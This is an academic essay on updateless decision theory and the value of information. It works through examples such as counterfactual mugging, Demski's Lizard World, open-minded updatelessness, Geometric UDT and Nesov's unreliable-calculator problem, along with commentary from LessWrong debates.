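Ye's principle also compares experiments with each other, which Good's theorem doesn't do. One experiment is more informative than another if you could reproduce the second's results by adding random noise to the first's, but not the other way round. In the running example, an agent could turn a test that is right 90% of the time into one that is right 80% of the time by reversing a random eighth of its readings. The better test therefore lets the agent match the average payoff in each world of any policy that uses the worse one. Before costs, the 80% test is worth 20 and the 90% test is worth 30.

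Ye takes no position on whether rational people have to be resolute. An updateless agent is resolute by design. It goes further than Ye requires, because it follows the plan that was best by its original prior, not just by its probabilities shortly before the experiment. Doubt about how it would update therefore gives it no reason to refuse information.

An updateless agent can still have reason to refuse an experiment if it doubts that it will follow its policy. If an updateless Ann has a probability ε of placing the losing bet despite her policy, looking is worth −ε/2 to her as well. Neth notes that any physical agent can malfunction, including an AI. But an updateful agent also has to worry about cases in which nothing malfunctions, such as the two-sided mugging, where it loses money because it updates correctly.

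### Evidence that misleads a careful updater

The same reversal can occur without any predictor. Ye discusses the unmarked clock, an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson that Ahmed and Salow turned into a betting problem. Its one hand points in one of four directions, numbered 1 to 4 around the dial. By looking from where you stand, you can learn only that the hand is in its actual position or one of the two next to it. If it points to 1, you can rule out 3 but not 2 or 4.

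You can bet that the number is even, bet that it is odd, or not bet. A correct bet wins 40 cents and a wrong one loses 60. Before you look, the four positions are equally likely, so either bet would lose 10 cents on average, and you are better off not betting.

Suppose you look while the hand is at 1, and you update on the fact that it is at 4, 1 or 2. Two of these are even, so you assign a probability of 2/3 to the number being even, bet on even, and lose. The same thing happens at every position, because the two neighbours of an odd number are even and the two neighbours of an even number are odd, so looking guarantees a loss of 60 cents.

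If you knew exactly what you saw, you could work out that the hand was at the middle of the three positions. The example assumes that you don't know exactly what you saw, just as you might see roughly how tall a tree is without knowing exactly how rough your impression is. Your evidence leaves open that the hand is at position 2, where you would have had different evidence.

An agent that chooses a policy can reverse these bets, betting on odd when it sees 4, 1 and 2. If it reliably responds to what it sees, it wins 40 cents every time. Looking is worth 40 cents to this agent and −60 cents to the one that updates.

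Ye says the policy should depend on whatever guides the agent's acts, which may be what the agent thinks its evidence is. The agent can then follow the policy without knowing what it has seen. Suppose it identifies its evidence correctly 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two neighbouring sets of positions. It then loses 40 cents on average if it follows the updater's bets and wins 20 cents if it reverses them. The updateless agent agrees to look at the clock in either case, as long as its prior includes how often it misreads it.

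(Ye points out that the updater could also avoid the loss by using a different updating rule, one that conditions on the fact that it has updated on this evidence. The example is therefore a problem for one way of updating, and not for every updateful agent.)

Ye's other example concerns attitudes to risk. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, a cautious person can give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. In the version Ye uses, a gamble's value is its lowest payoff plus each increase from one possible payoff to the next, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well.

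| | World 1 (1/6) | World 2 (1/3) | World 3 (1/2) | Risk-weighted value now | Value after ruling out world 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble L₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| Gamble L₂ | −1 | 4 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.22 |

This person currently prefers L₁ to L₂. Someone offers to tell them, for free, whether world 3 is the actual one. If it isn't, they will switch to L₂, and if it is, both gambles pay nothing. Accepting the offer therefore gives them the same payoffs as L₂, so a sophisticated chooser refuses it.

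An updateless agent, as defined here, maximises ordinary expected utility. It prefers L₂ with or without the information, so this exception doesn't affect it. But an agent could instead rank whole policies by their risk-weighted value and never revise its probabilities. That agent would choose L₁ whatever answer it heard, so the information would be worth nothing to it, but it would have no reason to avoid hearing it.

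### When looking is itself a sign

In some cases, the decision to look is evidence about what the agent wants to know. *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, 2023) discusses a simplified version of an example by Patrick Maher. A psychologist, Professor Finkelstein, has put a coin in each of two closed boxes, one black and one white. You may bet that the coin in the black box is heads up, gaining 1 if you are right and losing 2 if you are wrong. Before deciding whether to bet, you may look in the white box.

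Finkelstein left the black box's coin heads up if he predicted that you would look, and his predictions are right 60% of the time. Looking can't turn the coin over, but it is evidence that the coin shows heads. Suppose you look and are equally likely to see heads or tails in the white box. If you see heads, the black box's coin has an 80% chance of being heads, and if you see tails, it has a 40% chance. You would bet only after seeing heads, when the bet is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Given that you look, looking is therefore worth 0.2, while not betting is worth 0.

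A causal agent may still refuse. It doesn't treat the decision to look as evidence about the coin, so it evaluates looking using its current probability. If it is almost sure it won't look, this probability is close to 40%, assuming Finkelstein is equally reliable about people who don't look. At that probability, looking and then betting after heads is worth about −0.03. The agent expects that if it looked, it would treat its own looking as evidence and make a bet that is bad by its current probabilities.

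Dziurosz-Serafinowicz defends principled ratificationism, a rule that forbids an act if, supposing you have chosen it, some alternative has higher expected utility. He proves, under several assumptions, that looking always passes this test. If you suppose that you look, the probability of heads is 60%, and the usual argument for free information then applies.

He also calculates that not looking fails the test because, supposing you don't look, looking is worth 0.083 and not looking is worth 0. This calculation uses a 50% probability of heads if you don't look. But he also assumes that you are equally likely to look or not, and that the probability of heads is 50% overall and 60% if you look, so it must be 40% if you don't. With 40%, looking is worth about −0.03 and not looking is worth 0, so not looking also passes the test in this example. The correction doesn't affect the argument that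 looking passes.

For an updateless agent, it matters why looking is evidence about the black coin. If Finkelstein makes his prediction by working out the agent's policy, a policy of looking makes heads more likely, and the agent should look. Suppose instead that he leaves the coin tails up for people he expects to look and heads up for everyone else, and is right 90% of the time. An agent that doesn't look can bet straight away for an expected gain of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If it looks, the black coin has only a 10% chance of being heads, so looking would be worth at most 0.1 even if the white box revealed the coin exactly. The updateless agent should refuse to look, for much the same reason that it refused the camera.

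But suppose no one predicts the agent's behavior, and its curiosity is a symptom of a condition that its policy can't affect. If the agent gives each possible condition a fixed weight, a free experiment can't lower the value of its best policy, because the agent can ignore the result. It would refuse the experiment only if it conditioned its prior on its own policy, which is the mistake that kept the other agent away from the doctor.

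### Can information harm an updateless agent?

In 2024, LessWrong contributors debated this question under a post expressing scepticism about how many problems updateless reasoning would solve. According to the post, an agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns can respond well to its circumstances, but other agents may exploit this, as the other driver exploits someone who swerves whenever the camera shows danger. The post also describes updateless agents as scared to learn more and warns of commitment races, in which each agent rushes to commit to an aggressive course before it learns something that would make it back down.

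One commenter didn't recognise updatelessness in this description. The commenter said that for an updateless agent, learning means responding to new information as its earlier self would have wanted. Such an agent never needs to remain ignorant, because information doesn't turn it against the selves it would have been in other possible worlds. The commenter allowed one exception, in which another agent punishes the updateless agent specifically for learning something, but thought the punisher would have to make itself worse off to do this. Another commenter argued that information should never hurt, since the agent can always do what it would have done without it.

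The post's writer agreed that an updateless agent can learn, and conceded that the talk of fear was something of a caricature. The writer held that the agent uses its prior to decide whether an act should depend on a piece of information. Sometimes the prior will favour ignoring the information, perhaps because others would otherwise take advantage of the agent. No rule can settle this choice for all agents regardless of their beliefs, so agents with different priors may adopt policies that work badly together.

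The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Both accept that an updateless agent can receive information without having to act on it, and that its prior determines whether it acts. If the agent can ignore the information without losing anything and can rely on itself to follow its policy, then the information can't make it worse off, as judged by its own prior.

The commenter's exception is too narrow. The driver who responds only to the camera gets 10 by going straight at someone who has one, and would have got 0 by swerving, so this driver gains by reacting to what the agent knows. The driver profits only because the agent is willing to swerve, as the commenter could point out, but refusing to swerve would deter only drivers who could predict the refusal. This driver responds only to the camera, so the agent does better to leave it behind.

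The writer's main worry applies even if nobody penalises the agent for being informed. Suppose each of the two drivers has a camera and considers two possibilities. In the first, the other driver can predict policies, and will yield to anyone whose policy is never to swerve and go straight at anyone else. In the second, the other driver will go straight no matter what. Ignoring the camera and going straight gets 10 in the first case and −50 in the second. Swerving whenever the other driver goes straight gets 0 in both. Ignoring the camera is therefore the better policy if the first possibility has a probability above 5/6.

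With a prior of 0.9, a driver expects 4 from ignoring the camera, but with a prior of 0.8 it expects −2. So one updateless driver can ignore a picture that another, with a slightly different prior, would act on. If both have a prior of 0.9, each sees the other coming in time to swerve but goes straight, because that is still the best policy by its prior, and each gets −50. The cameras do them no harm, since both would have gone straight without them.

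The remaining disagreement is about whether capable agents would have priors that lead to this. The writer had seen no convincing argument that most highly capable AI systems would form beliefs that let them coordinate, and suspected that updateless agents would do worse on average in complicated environments. The commenter's point about receiving information doesn't answer that concern, because an agent can accept every observation and still use them poorly because of its prior.

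## Does an updateless agent with a broad prior learn from experiments?

The two drivers with cameras could disagree about whether to act on the picture because their priors differed slightly, but both priors contained only the two possibilities given in the example. Abram Demski (*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, 2024) asks how a real agent would get a prior that fits its situation so neatly. An agent that starts out ignorant needs a broad prior, covering a huge range of worlds, or it could never discover which world it is in. Demski argues that an updateless agent with a prior this broad will probably not learn.

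### Three conditions and some lizards

Theorists who say that an updateless agent pays Omega usually treat the probabilities in the story as the agent's prior, as if it had started out knowing them. In Demski's more realistic account, the agent has been around for a while and has learned a fair amount about the world, it has enough evidence to be confident that it now faces this particular decision, and nothing else in its prior would sway its choice.

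An updateful agent can usually take the third condition for granted, because it discards worlds that its evidence contradicts. The condition is a demanding assumption for an updateless agent. A common choice of broad prior is Solomonoff's, which gives some weight to every world that a computer program could generate, and more weight to worlds with shorter programs. This prior includes many peculiar worlds, and an updateless agent never discards any of them.

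Demski's example is Lizard World. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to life on Earth and life among lizards who value updateful behaviour for its own sake. The lizards richly reward any agent whose policy is to act as an updateful agent would in both worlds. (Following this policy for the sake of the reward is itself updateless, but we assume the lizards overlook that.) The agent finds itself on Earth, and Omega asks for $100. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 if the agent is on Earth, so if the lizards' reward exceeds that, the policy with the highest expected utility is to refuse, even though the agent can see that it isn't among lizards.

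### A world that pays for ignoring tests

The same thing can happen to the test in the running example. Suppose worlds A and B have a combined probability of 0.999, split in the same proportions as before, and the remaining 0.001 goes to a strange world with no test and no choice between a and b. Someone there works out the agent's policy and pays the agent R if, in the ordinary worlds, it would choose a regardless of what a test showed.

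| Policy | Average in ordinary worlds (weight 0.999) | Strange world (weight 0.001) | Expected utility by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and follow the reading | 85 | 0 | 84.915 |
| Skip the test and do a, whatever a test would have shown | 60 | R | 59.94 + 0.001R |

The second policy is better when 0.001R exceeds 24.975, or when R exceeds 24,975. Just above that, the test is still worth something, but less than it costs. Its value before costs is 29.97 − 0.001R, which reaches zero when R is 29,970. Beyond that, the agent wouldn't act on the reading even if the test were free.

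This doesn't contradict the proof that updateful and updateless agents choose the same acts, because the strange world violates separation. What happens there depends on how the agent would respond to readings it never receives there. The reward also has to be about 250 times the best payoff in worlds A and B. If no outcome could be worth more than 100, the strange world would need a probability above 0.2 to have the same effect. Repetition raises the required reward further, so an agent that expects to face the choice a thousand times, with a single reward of R, would follow the tests unless R exceeded 24,975,000.

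But a broad prior may contain worlds with rewards of any size. Demski considers the reply that, if utility is bounded, lizards who reward conduct across many worlds would have to spread their rewards thinly. He suspects they could avoid this by rewarding only agents that comply in every world.

### Would an opposite world cancel the reward?

Suppose the prior also contains a second strange world, with the same probability of 0.001, whose inhabitant gives a reward of R to any agent that would not always do a. Every policy now receives R in exactly one of the two strange worlds. Testing and following the reading is worth 0.998 × 85 + 0.001R, and skipping the test is worth 0.998 × 60 + 0.001R, so testing is better by 24.95 however large R is.

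A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objected that lizards affect the agent's behaviour only if those that reward a policy outweigh the anti-lizards that penalise it, and saw no general reason to expect this. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, but still doubted that everything would cancel. His revised claim is that if nobody designed an agent's prior with this problem in mind, alternatives that look delusional to us will often influence the agent more than what it knows about its own situation.

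Exact cancellation is a demanding assumption. If R is a million and the second strange world has a probability of 0.00097 instead of 0.001, the leftover reward is worth 30 to an agent that ignores the test. This 3% mismatch is enough to make the agent ignore it, and the probabilities have to match more closely as the rewards get larger.

To show that the possible rewards from strange inhabitants cancel, we need an argument about the particular prior, because the agent's ignorance of what they want isn't enough. Opposite rewards get equal weight if the prior was built to treat each policy and its negation alike, but Solomonoff's prior wasn't. It halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so if specifying "anything except always doing a" takes one more bit than specifying "always doing a", a reward for the first gets half the weight of a reward for the second. Symmetry is also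 implausible for worlds with a history, where the process that produced the inhabitants also shaped their tastes.

### Why evidence doesn't help

Another commenter asked Demski why this should trouble updateless agents more than others. An updateful agent might start out convinced that a God who never intervenes in this life will reward people after death for not eating apples. It would then avoid apples all its life.

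Demski agrees that updateful agents have this problem, and adds that updateless agents have both this problem and the one with lizards. But he thinks it matters that an updateful agent can do something about the God hypothesis. The hypothesis makes some observations more or less likely, so evidence can count against it. A prior that favours simplicity may penalise it for its complexity. Someone who can tell the agent how good its options are can also correct its expectations directly.

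None of these works well against the lizards. Neither evidence that the agent is on Earth nor any correction of the agent's expectations changes the lizards' prior weight. Demski doesn't expect a preference for simplicity to rule them out either, though he is less sure of this, because a hypothesis might lose some weight for having to single out Earth.

Separation again explains the contrast. The God's reward depends on what the agent eats in the world where the God exists, so if the agent observes something ten times as likely without the God, the reward has to be about ten times as large to stop the agent from eating apples, whether or not it updates. The updateless agent can respond to the observation without updating, because its policy can be to eat apples after that observation and abstain otherwise. It can't do the same with the strange world, where any policy that ever departs from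 a loses the payment.

### Is the agent making a mistake?

Demski opens his essay with a different example, a counterfactual mugging that never ends. (He makes tails the losing side, but here it is still heads.) Omega tosses a coin once, it lands heads, and the agent pays $100. A week later, Omega asks for another $100 because of the same toss, and will keep asking every week forever. Had the coin landed tails, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 in each week that the agent would have paid after heads.

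Each weekly payment has the same expected gain under the prior as the first, $4,950. Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments, values each dollar equally and discounts the future so that the totals are finite. After a hundred weeks, the agent has paid $10,000 to benefit a world it has known since the first day is not the actual one. Demski expects that many people who would pay once would feel foolish by then.

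Several readers didn't share the intuition behind the example. One compared the case to an ordinary mugging in which Omega asks for payment in instalments, and another was inclined to pay every time. Demski accepted that the example mainly persuades people who already share the intuition, and thought the lizard example made the point better.

An imaginary critic in the essay sees nothing wrong with this. The critic argues that an updateless agent gives up utility in its actual situation only when its prior supplies a good reason, and that it has nothing better to go by, since the prior is the most accurate description of reality it can give. On this view, the test is worth nothing if R is large enough. The agent would understand a reading of "B" but would still choose a, because it is trading 25 units in the ordinary worlds for R in the strange one. Anyone who approves of paying Omega has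 already approved of trades like that.

Demski answers that a reason supplied by the prior needn't be a good one. In counterfactual mugging, we stipulate that the coin is fair, so the agent should respect the weight on tails. But the weight of 0.001 on a world that pays people to ignore tests is only what the agent happened to start with, before it knew anything. The critic replies that an agent will always rate its own beliefs as the most useful ones to have. Demski points out that this holds only against alternatives that the agent can write out in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers, or that her own will be more accurate next year, without knowing what those beliefs are.

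Another commenter suggested that the problem is the philosophical question of what a prior should contain, and has little to do with learning. That seems right about the strange world, where the agent calculates correctly and only the 0.001 is open to criticism. But it doesn't support the claim that the theory can guide agents' actions. The standard solutions to Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging assume that the agent has found out which problem it faces and acts accordingly. If an updateless agent with a broad prior can find this out and then act on something else, those solutions apply only to agents whose priors rule out such interference, and the theory doesn't specify which priors do.

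### A learning property

Demski formalises the missing assumption as a condition called "Learning-UDT". Let P₀ be the agent's original prior, and let Pₙ be P₀ updated on everything the agent has observed by time n. An agent satisfies Learning-UDT if, for every n, there is a time tₙ after which all its decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ. The agent still chooses policies as an updateless agent does.

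The agent can learn from experiments without updating. It can keep using P₀, as long as P₀'s recommendations eventually agree with those of P₁, P₂ and all the rest. If separation and additivity held, P₀ and its updated versions would favour the same acts. Agreement is impossible in the endless mugging, because P₀ recommends paying every week, while P₁, which includes the fact that the coin landed heads, recommends refusing.

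His other condition, "Eventual Learning", lets the probabilities change. At each time t, the agent follows the policy that is best according to P_f(t), where f(t) increases without limit as t does. The agent therefore takes every observation into account eventually, though with a delay.

The size of the lag matters. If f(t) = t, there is no lag and the agent is updateful, although it still meets both definitions. Demski has a slower rate in mind. Suppose f(t) is t/10 rounded down, with t in weeks, and the agent sees the coin in week 1. It pays for nine weeks and stops in week 10, when the toss enters its probabilities. If Omega tosses a new coin every week instead, the latest toss is always too recent to have entered the agent's probabilities, so it pays every time. This fits what Demski wants, which is an agent that learns to recognise muggings and pays in new ones but doesn't keep paying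 for an old coin.

He was already looking for the right lag in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), which asks whether an agent can avoid relying on beliefs that are too early to be sensible, in a principled way and without taking in knowledge it ought to be updateless about. In the later essay, he uses Eventual Learning mainly to show what an updateless agent can fail to do, and doesn't insist that rational agents must satisfy it. He also leaves open whether any rich prior would let an ordinary updateless agent satisfy Learning-UDT while still paying in muggings with new coins.

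An updateless agent could also learn if, without changing its decision theory, we restrict its prior so that one world's payoffs depend only to a limited extent on what the agent does in others. Demski compares this to the common assumption in the study of learning that the environment contains no traps. An agent that risks an irreversible disaster has reason not to explore, so researchers studying how well agents learn by exploring assume that such disasters can't happen. The critic objects that unless reality limits these connections between worlds, restricting the prior amounts to advising people to be delusional. Demski concedes that reality may allow endless muggings and lizards, but suggests that an agent with finite computing power can only believe in finitely many such connections at once, which might provide the limit.

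### Changing the prior without updating

The reference entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* applies that term to proposals that let an agent's probabilities change somewhat without fully updating on the evidence. The term comes from a 2023 post of the same name by Macé, Clifton and Kollin. Their agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never conceived of. It asks what prior it should have had at the outset, given everything it can now conceive of, and then follows the policy that would have been best by that prior. In the comments on Demski's essay, one of the three added that reflection on how to set priors could also prompt a revision.

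This differs from updating because the agent asks what was reasonable to believe at the start rather than what has turned out to be true. Suppose it reflects on the strange world and decides that a probability of 0.001 was always far too high, and that one in 100,000 would have been reasonable. Ignoring the test is then the better policy only if R exceeds 2,499,975. The agent would reach the same conclusion in any world, including the strange one. It still pays Omega in counterfactual mugging, because the coin was fair at the start, however it landed.

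Demski argues for allowing such revisions because we don't know exactly what our own prior is. Suppose we wanted to build an AI that acted on our prior, and we had narrowed that prior down to two candidates, one of which would lead to a catastrophe by the standards of the other. We would want the AI to find out which candidate was right and use that one, instead of permanently compromising between them. He thinks we are in the same position, still working out which prior to be updateless about.

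An open-minded agent gives up some consistency over time. By its original prior, the agent that stops paying in week 10 earns an expected $44,550 from the endless mugging, while one that never stops earns $257,400 in the first year alone (ignoring discounting). Because the agent can foresee this, it would pay a lot at the start to turn itself into one that never stops. This is the same kind of disagreement with itself that led people to abandon updating.

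The critic in Demski's essay argues that any departure from updatelessness gives an agent an incentive to rebuild itself as an updateless one. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that updateless agents wouldn't rebuild themselves too. A property "tiles" when an agent that has it would keep it over time, and he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic tiling results for several versions of UDT, which hold only under certain conditions. One of Demski's readers had already described a case that any such conditions must exclude. An agent's decision today to make itself do something later may be correlated with different facts than the later decision is, so even an updateless agent may not want its later self to choose updatelessly. Demski thought that excluding this case would require the substantial assumption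 that the environment responds only to what an agent's policy is, not to how or when the agent arrives at it.

Other people can also exploit an agent's willingness to revise. Macé and colleagues illustrate this with the two-driver game. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and the other driver swerves, −1 if she swerves and the other goes straight, and −10 if they crash. The other driver moves first but can predict her policy. Knowing only of drivers like this one, she commits to going straight whatever happens, and expects the other driver to yield. If the other driver goes straight anyway, she realizes that some drivers might be crazy and never swerve. Suppose she decides she should have given this a probability p from the start. Under that prior, always going straight has an expected value of −10p, while swerving when the other driver goes straight has an expected value of −1. She therefore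 swerves if p is above 0.1.

A sane driver who can foresee this will go straight so that the idea occurs to her. Alice then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice, who sticks to her plan whatever occurs to her, would have got 0. But the closed-minded Alice crashes whenever she meets a driver who really is crazy. Macé and colleagues show that no approach can always be both optimal by the revised prior and immune to this kind of exploitation, and they prefer optimality.

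The post *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* gives a condition under which an agent can safely leave a decision to its later self. The expected utility of deciding on an act now must be no higher than the value the agent now expects its later self to assign to that act. This condition fails if the agent expects its later estimates to be badly wrong, or if it faces an opponent who can see a commitment made now but isn't clever enough to predict a later choice.

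One commenter on Demski's essay thought there could be no general test for safety, because somebody might punish an agent for revising even its view of which prior to endorse. The commenter saw a choice between updating, which leaves an agent open to traps, and not updating, which entrenches it forever. Demski replied that over a series of muggings an agent can pay in some and refuse in others, and so get some of the benefit of each. The commenter answered that the choice is just as stark in each case. A later review of the essay agreed with the commenter on the principle that an agent can't be perfectly updateless and also learn, because learning means eventually letting go of worlds that a perfectly updateless agent would stay connected to.

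Revising a prior can even hinder learning. Sterkenburg and de Heide found that an existing proposal for Bayesians who add new statistical hypotheses over time loses the classical guarantee that the agent's predictions will converge on those of the true hypothesis. They offer a "forward-looking" version that keeps a form of the guarantee. Their agents update, so the result doesn't carry over directly to updateless agents, but it suggests that being open to new hypotheses doesn't ensure convergence on the truth.

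### Letting the hypotheses bargain

Demski's essay gives a reason for revising the prior but no rule for doing it. He discusses one idea, which he credits to Scott Garrabrant and a contributor called Diffractor, of treating the weights as the outcome of a negotiation between possibilities. In his example, Omega will ask for $100 five times on the same coin, and the agent starts with $500. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth on each side of the coin, rather than the average over the two sides.

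| Times the agent pays | Final wealth after tails | Final wealth after heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 10,500 | 400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 20,500 | 300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 30,500 | 200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 40,500 | 100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 50,500 | 0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. The product comes from the Nash bargaining solution, a standard way of dividing gains between parties that maximises the product of each party's gain over a fallback. Demski sets the fallback at zero for both sides.

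*Geometric UDT*, which he published in November 2025, turns this into a proposal. It begins with a superintelligent machine that has to find out whether people value puppies or rainbows, each with a prior probability of 0.5. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The machine can find out which they value within three seconds.

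| Policy | Expected utility if people care only about their own world | Expected utility if they care equally about both |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the other thing | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, an updateless machine learns what people want and provides it. In the last column, the puppy-lovers also want puppies in the world where people love rainbows, and the rainbow-lovers also want rainbows in the world where people love puppies. Demski calls such preferences "nosy neighbours". With these preferences, the best policy according to the prior is to produce rainbows everywhere and ignore what people turn out to want. Demski would rather not give nosy preferences a probability of zero, because human values may well be nosy.

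Under Geometric UDT, the fallback is what an updateful agent would do. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximises

Πᵢ [EUᵢ(π) − EUᵢ(π₀)]

where π₀ is the fallback policy and EUᵢ is expected utility according to hypothesis i. With nosy preferences, the fallback gives 90 to the puppy hypothesis and 100 to the rainbow hypothesis. Any extra rainbows would come at the expense of puppies, so there is nothing to trade, and the machine makes what people value. By the original prior, this gives up 5 units. Demski describes the agent as replacing its "honest" prior with a "fair" one. It still acts on a policy that is best by some fixed set of weights, but they are no longer the weights it started with.

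The same procedure restores the value of the test. Here the ordinary worlds are one hypothesis and the strange world is another. The fallback is to test and follow the reading, which yields 85 in the ordinary worlds and 0 in the strange one. Collecting R would reduce the payoff in the ordinary worlds to 60. The payoff under each hypothesis must be at least what the fallback yields, so the agent turns R down, however large it is.

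A commenter on *Geometric UDT* thought the original agent had been right, arguing that if neither set of values depends on which world we are in, there is no point in finding out, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski replied that whatever our true values are, we know that Geometric UDT serves them better. That claim is too strong for his own example. If people love rainbows and care about both worlds, producing rainbows everywhere is worth 200 to them, while the bargain is worth 100. The procedure does guarantee that each hypothesis about our values does at least as well as it would have done with an updateful machine. This matters most to someone who fears that the prior favors values other than their own.

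The proposal also has trouble when two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes. No policy can improve on the fallback for both, so the product is never above zero and the agent has no reason to choose even those trades that would benefit every other hypothesis. A very broad set of hypotheses may contain an opposite for every member. Demski suggests requiring improvement only for a coalition of hypotheses large enough to be very likely to include the right values, but he doesn't work this out.

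As in Demski's *Coherent Care*, the agent pays Omega if heads and tails belong to the same hypothesis. If they are separate hypotheses, the agent must now refuse, where before it could choose to, because paying would leave the heads hypothesis $100 below its fallback. The agent in the five-round example could pay twice only because its fallback was $0. With an updateful fallback, the fallback for heads would be the $500 the agent could keep by refusing, so it wouldn't pay even once.

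## What if the result is a calculation, or something the agent never foresaw?

Every policy so far has been a list of acts, one for each possible observation. To compare policies, the agent needs to know which observations it might receive and how likely each one is in each world. A real agent often doesn't know this. It learns some things by calculation, where only one answer is possible, and others from events it never imagined.

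### Paying for a digit of pi

Suppose that act a yields 100 units of utility if the millionth digit of pi is even, and act b yields 100 if it is odd. The agent doesn't know which it is and gives each a probability of 0.5. It can run a program that calculates the digit, which uses up 5 units. Without the program, either act has an expected utility of 50. With it, the agent can do a if the digit is even and b if it is odd, which yields 100, or 95 after subtracting the 5. The calculation therefore adds 50 units before the subtraction, and the agent should run the program, just as it ran the test.

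Worlds A and B were both possible, but here the agent averages over an "even" world and an "odd" world, one of which is impossible because the digit follows from the definition of pi. Uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows is called logical uncertainty. The standard axioms of probability don't allow it, because they give a probability of one to every logical consequence of what the agent is certain of. A prior that satisfied them would already put all its weight on the correct parity, so the calculation would be worth nothing. But the agent can't write down that prior without knowing the digit, which is what it is deciding whether to calculate.

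An agent with limited computing power therefore has to give weight to descriptions of the world that it hasn't yet refuted, even though some contain a hidden contradiction. It also has to avoid reasoning too thoroughly about the contradictory ones. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so an agent that worked out all the consequences of the wrong parity could "prove" that act a pays a million. The agent needs a rough description in which the digit is odd, b pays 100 and everything else is as usual. In Wei Dai's theory, such descriptions would have to come from the mathematical intuition subroutine.

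If the program outputs an odd digit, the agent does b. As with the test, the agent makes the same choice whether it keeps the contradicted world or drops it.

It matters whether Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Suppose Omega asks for $100 because the digit is odd, and would have given $10,000 to an agent disposed to pay had the digit been even. An agent that has calculated the digit and still pays is giving up $100 for the sake of a world that could never have existed. Paying looks less absurd in a long series of such offers, each on a different digit that Omega picked without regard to its parity. About half the digits will be even, so an agent that always pays gets an average of about $4,950 per offer in the actual world. An agent that refuses whenever it has calculated an odd digit gets nothing. If there is only one offer, though, the payer's only defence is that it once didn't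 know the digit.

### An unreliable calculator

Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, has another case that combines calculation with observation. You are taking a test that asks whether Q is even, where Q is a complicated formula for some whole number. You can't work it out yourself, and both answers seem equally likely to you. You have a calculator that gives the right parity 99% of the time, and its errors are random. You type in the formula, the display shows "even", and you write "even" on your sheet.

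Omega now appears and asks you to consider the branch in which the calculator showed "odd" for the same formula on the same occasion. Omega will write whatever answer you choose on the test sheet in that branch, regardless of what your counterpart there would have written. Which answer should you choose?

Ranking the policies by the prior favors having Omega write "odd", which is what not copying means in the table. Copying means having Omega write "even", the answer your own calculator gave. "Even" can seem right because you are 99% sure that Q is even, and Q is the same number in both branches.

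| Parity of Q | Display | Prior probability | Sheet if you copy | Sheet if you don't copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | "even" | 0.495 | Right | Right |
| Even | "odd" | 0.005 | Right | Wrong |
| Odd | "odd" | 0.495 | Wrong | Right |
| Odd | "even" | 0.005 | Wrong | Wrong |
| Expected score out of 100 | | | 50 | 99 |

Copying puts "even" on every sheet, whatever the calculator showed, so it scores no better than guessing without a calculator. If you don't copy, the sheet in each branch matches that branch's display, and the calculator is worth 49 points.

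These scores assume that the two parities are equally likely, that the calculator is equally reliable for both, and that each sheet counts in proportion to the probability of its branch. They also assume that Omega appears whenever the display shows "even", whether or not that is correct, and never when it shows "odd". Most of the disagreement in the comments was about this last assumption, and several readers said they would need to know what rules Omega was following.

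One commenter, in an exchange with Nesov, calculated that copying and not copying both score 99. If Q is even, which is 99% likely given the display, your choice affects only the 1% of branches that show "odd". If Q is odd, which is 1% likely, your choice affects the 99% of branches that show "odd". The expected gain and loss are therefore equal. Another reader who did the same calculation chose "odd" out of caution, preferring the certainty of being wrong in a few branches to a small risk of being wrong in all of them.

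The commenter assumed that Omega visits one branch at random, and that you would have had the same power if it had visited a branch showing "odd". A third reader thought your counterpart makes the mirror image of your decision. If we take that to mean that each of you decides what gets written on the other's sheet, copying does very badly.

| Where Omega appears | Score for copying | Score for not copying |
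|---|---|---|
| Only where the display shows "even" | 50 | 99 |
| In one branch, picked at random | 99 | 99 |
| In every branch, with each test-taker answering for the other display | 1 | 99 |

So copying is never better, though in one version it does equally well. The commenter accepted that if Omega came only to branches showing "even", the probability of Q being even would be 50%. He and Nesov were largely evaluating different problems.

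They also disagreed about method. The commenter argued that it is a mistake to treat an observation as given and then not update on it. In the commenter's example, an urn has either 90% red balls and 10% blue or the reverse, with equal probability. You have drawn a red ball and put it back. A second draw is worth 1 if it matches the first ball's colour and −2 if it doesn't. If you take the first ball as given but still treat red and blue as equally likely, you calculate an expected value of −0.5 for the second draw, but the correct value is 0.46. Nesov replied that every thought experiment has to take something as given, since otherwise we would have to average over all possible thought experiments.

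The urn example shows a real mistake, but an agent makes it only if it ignores how likely the first ball was in each world. The updateless procedure includes those probabilities. By the prior, the probability of two red balls is 0.41 and the probability of red then blue is 0.09, so drawing again after red adds 0.41 − 2 × 0.09 = 0.23 to the policy's value. Dividing by 0.5, the probability of drawing red first, gives 0.46. The sum in Nesov's case likewise includes how likely the display was in each world.

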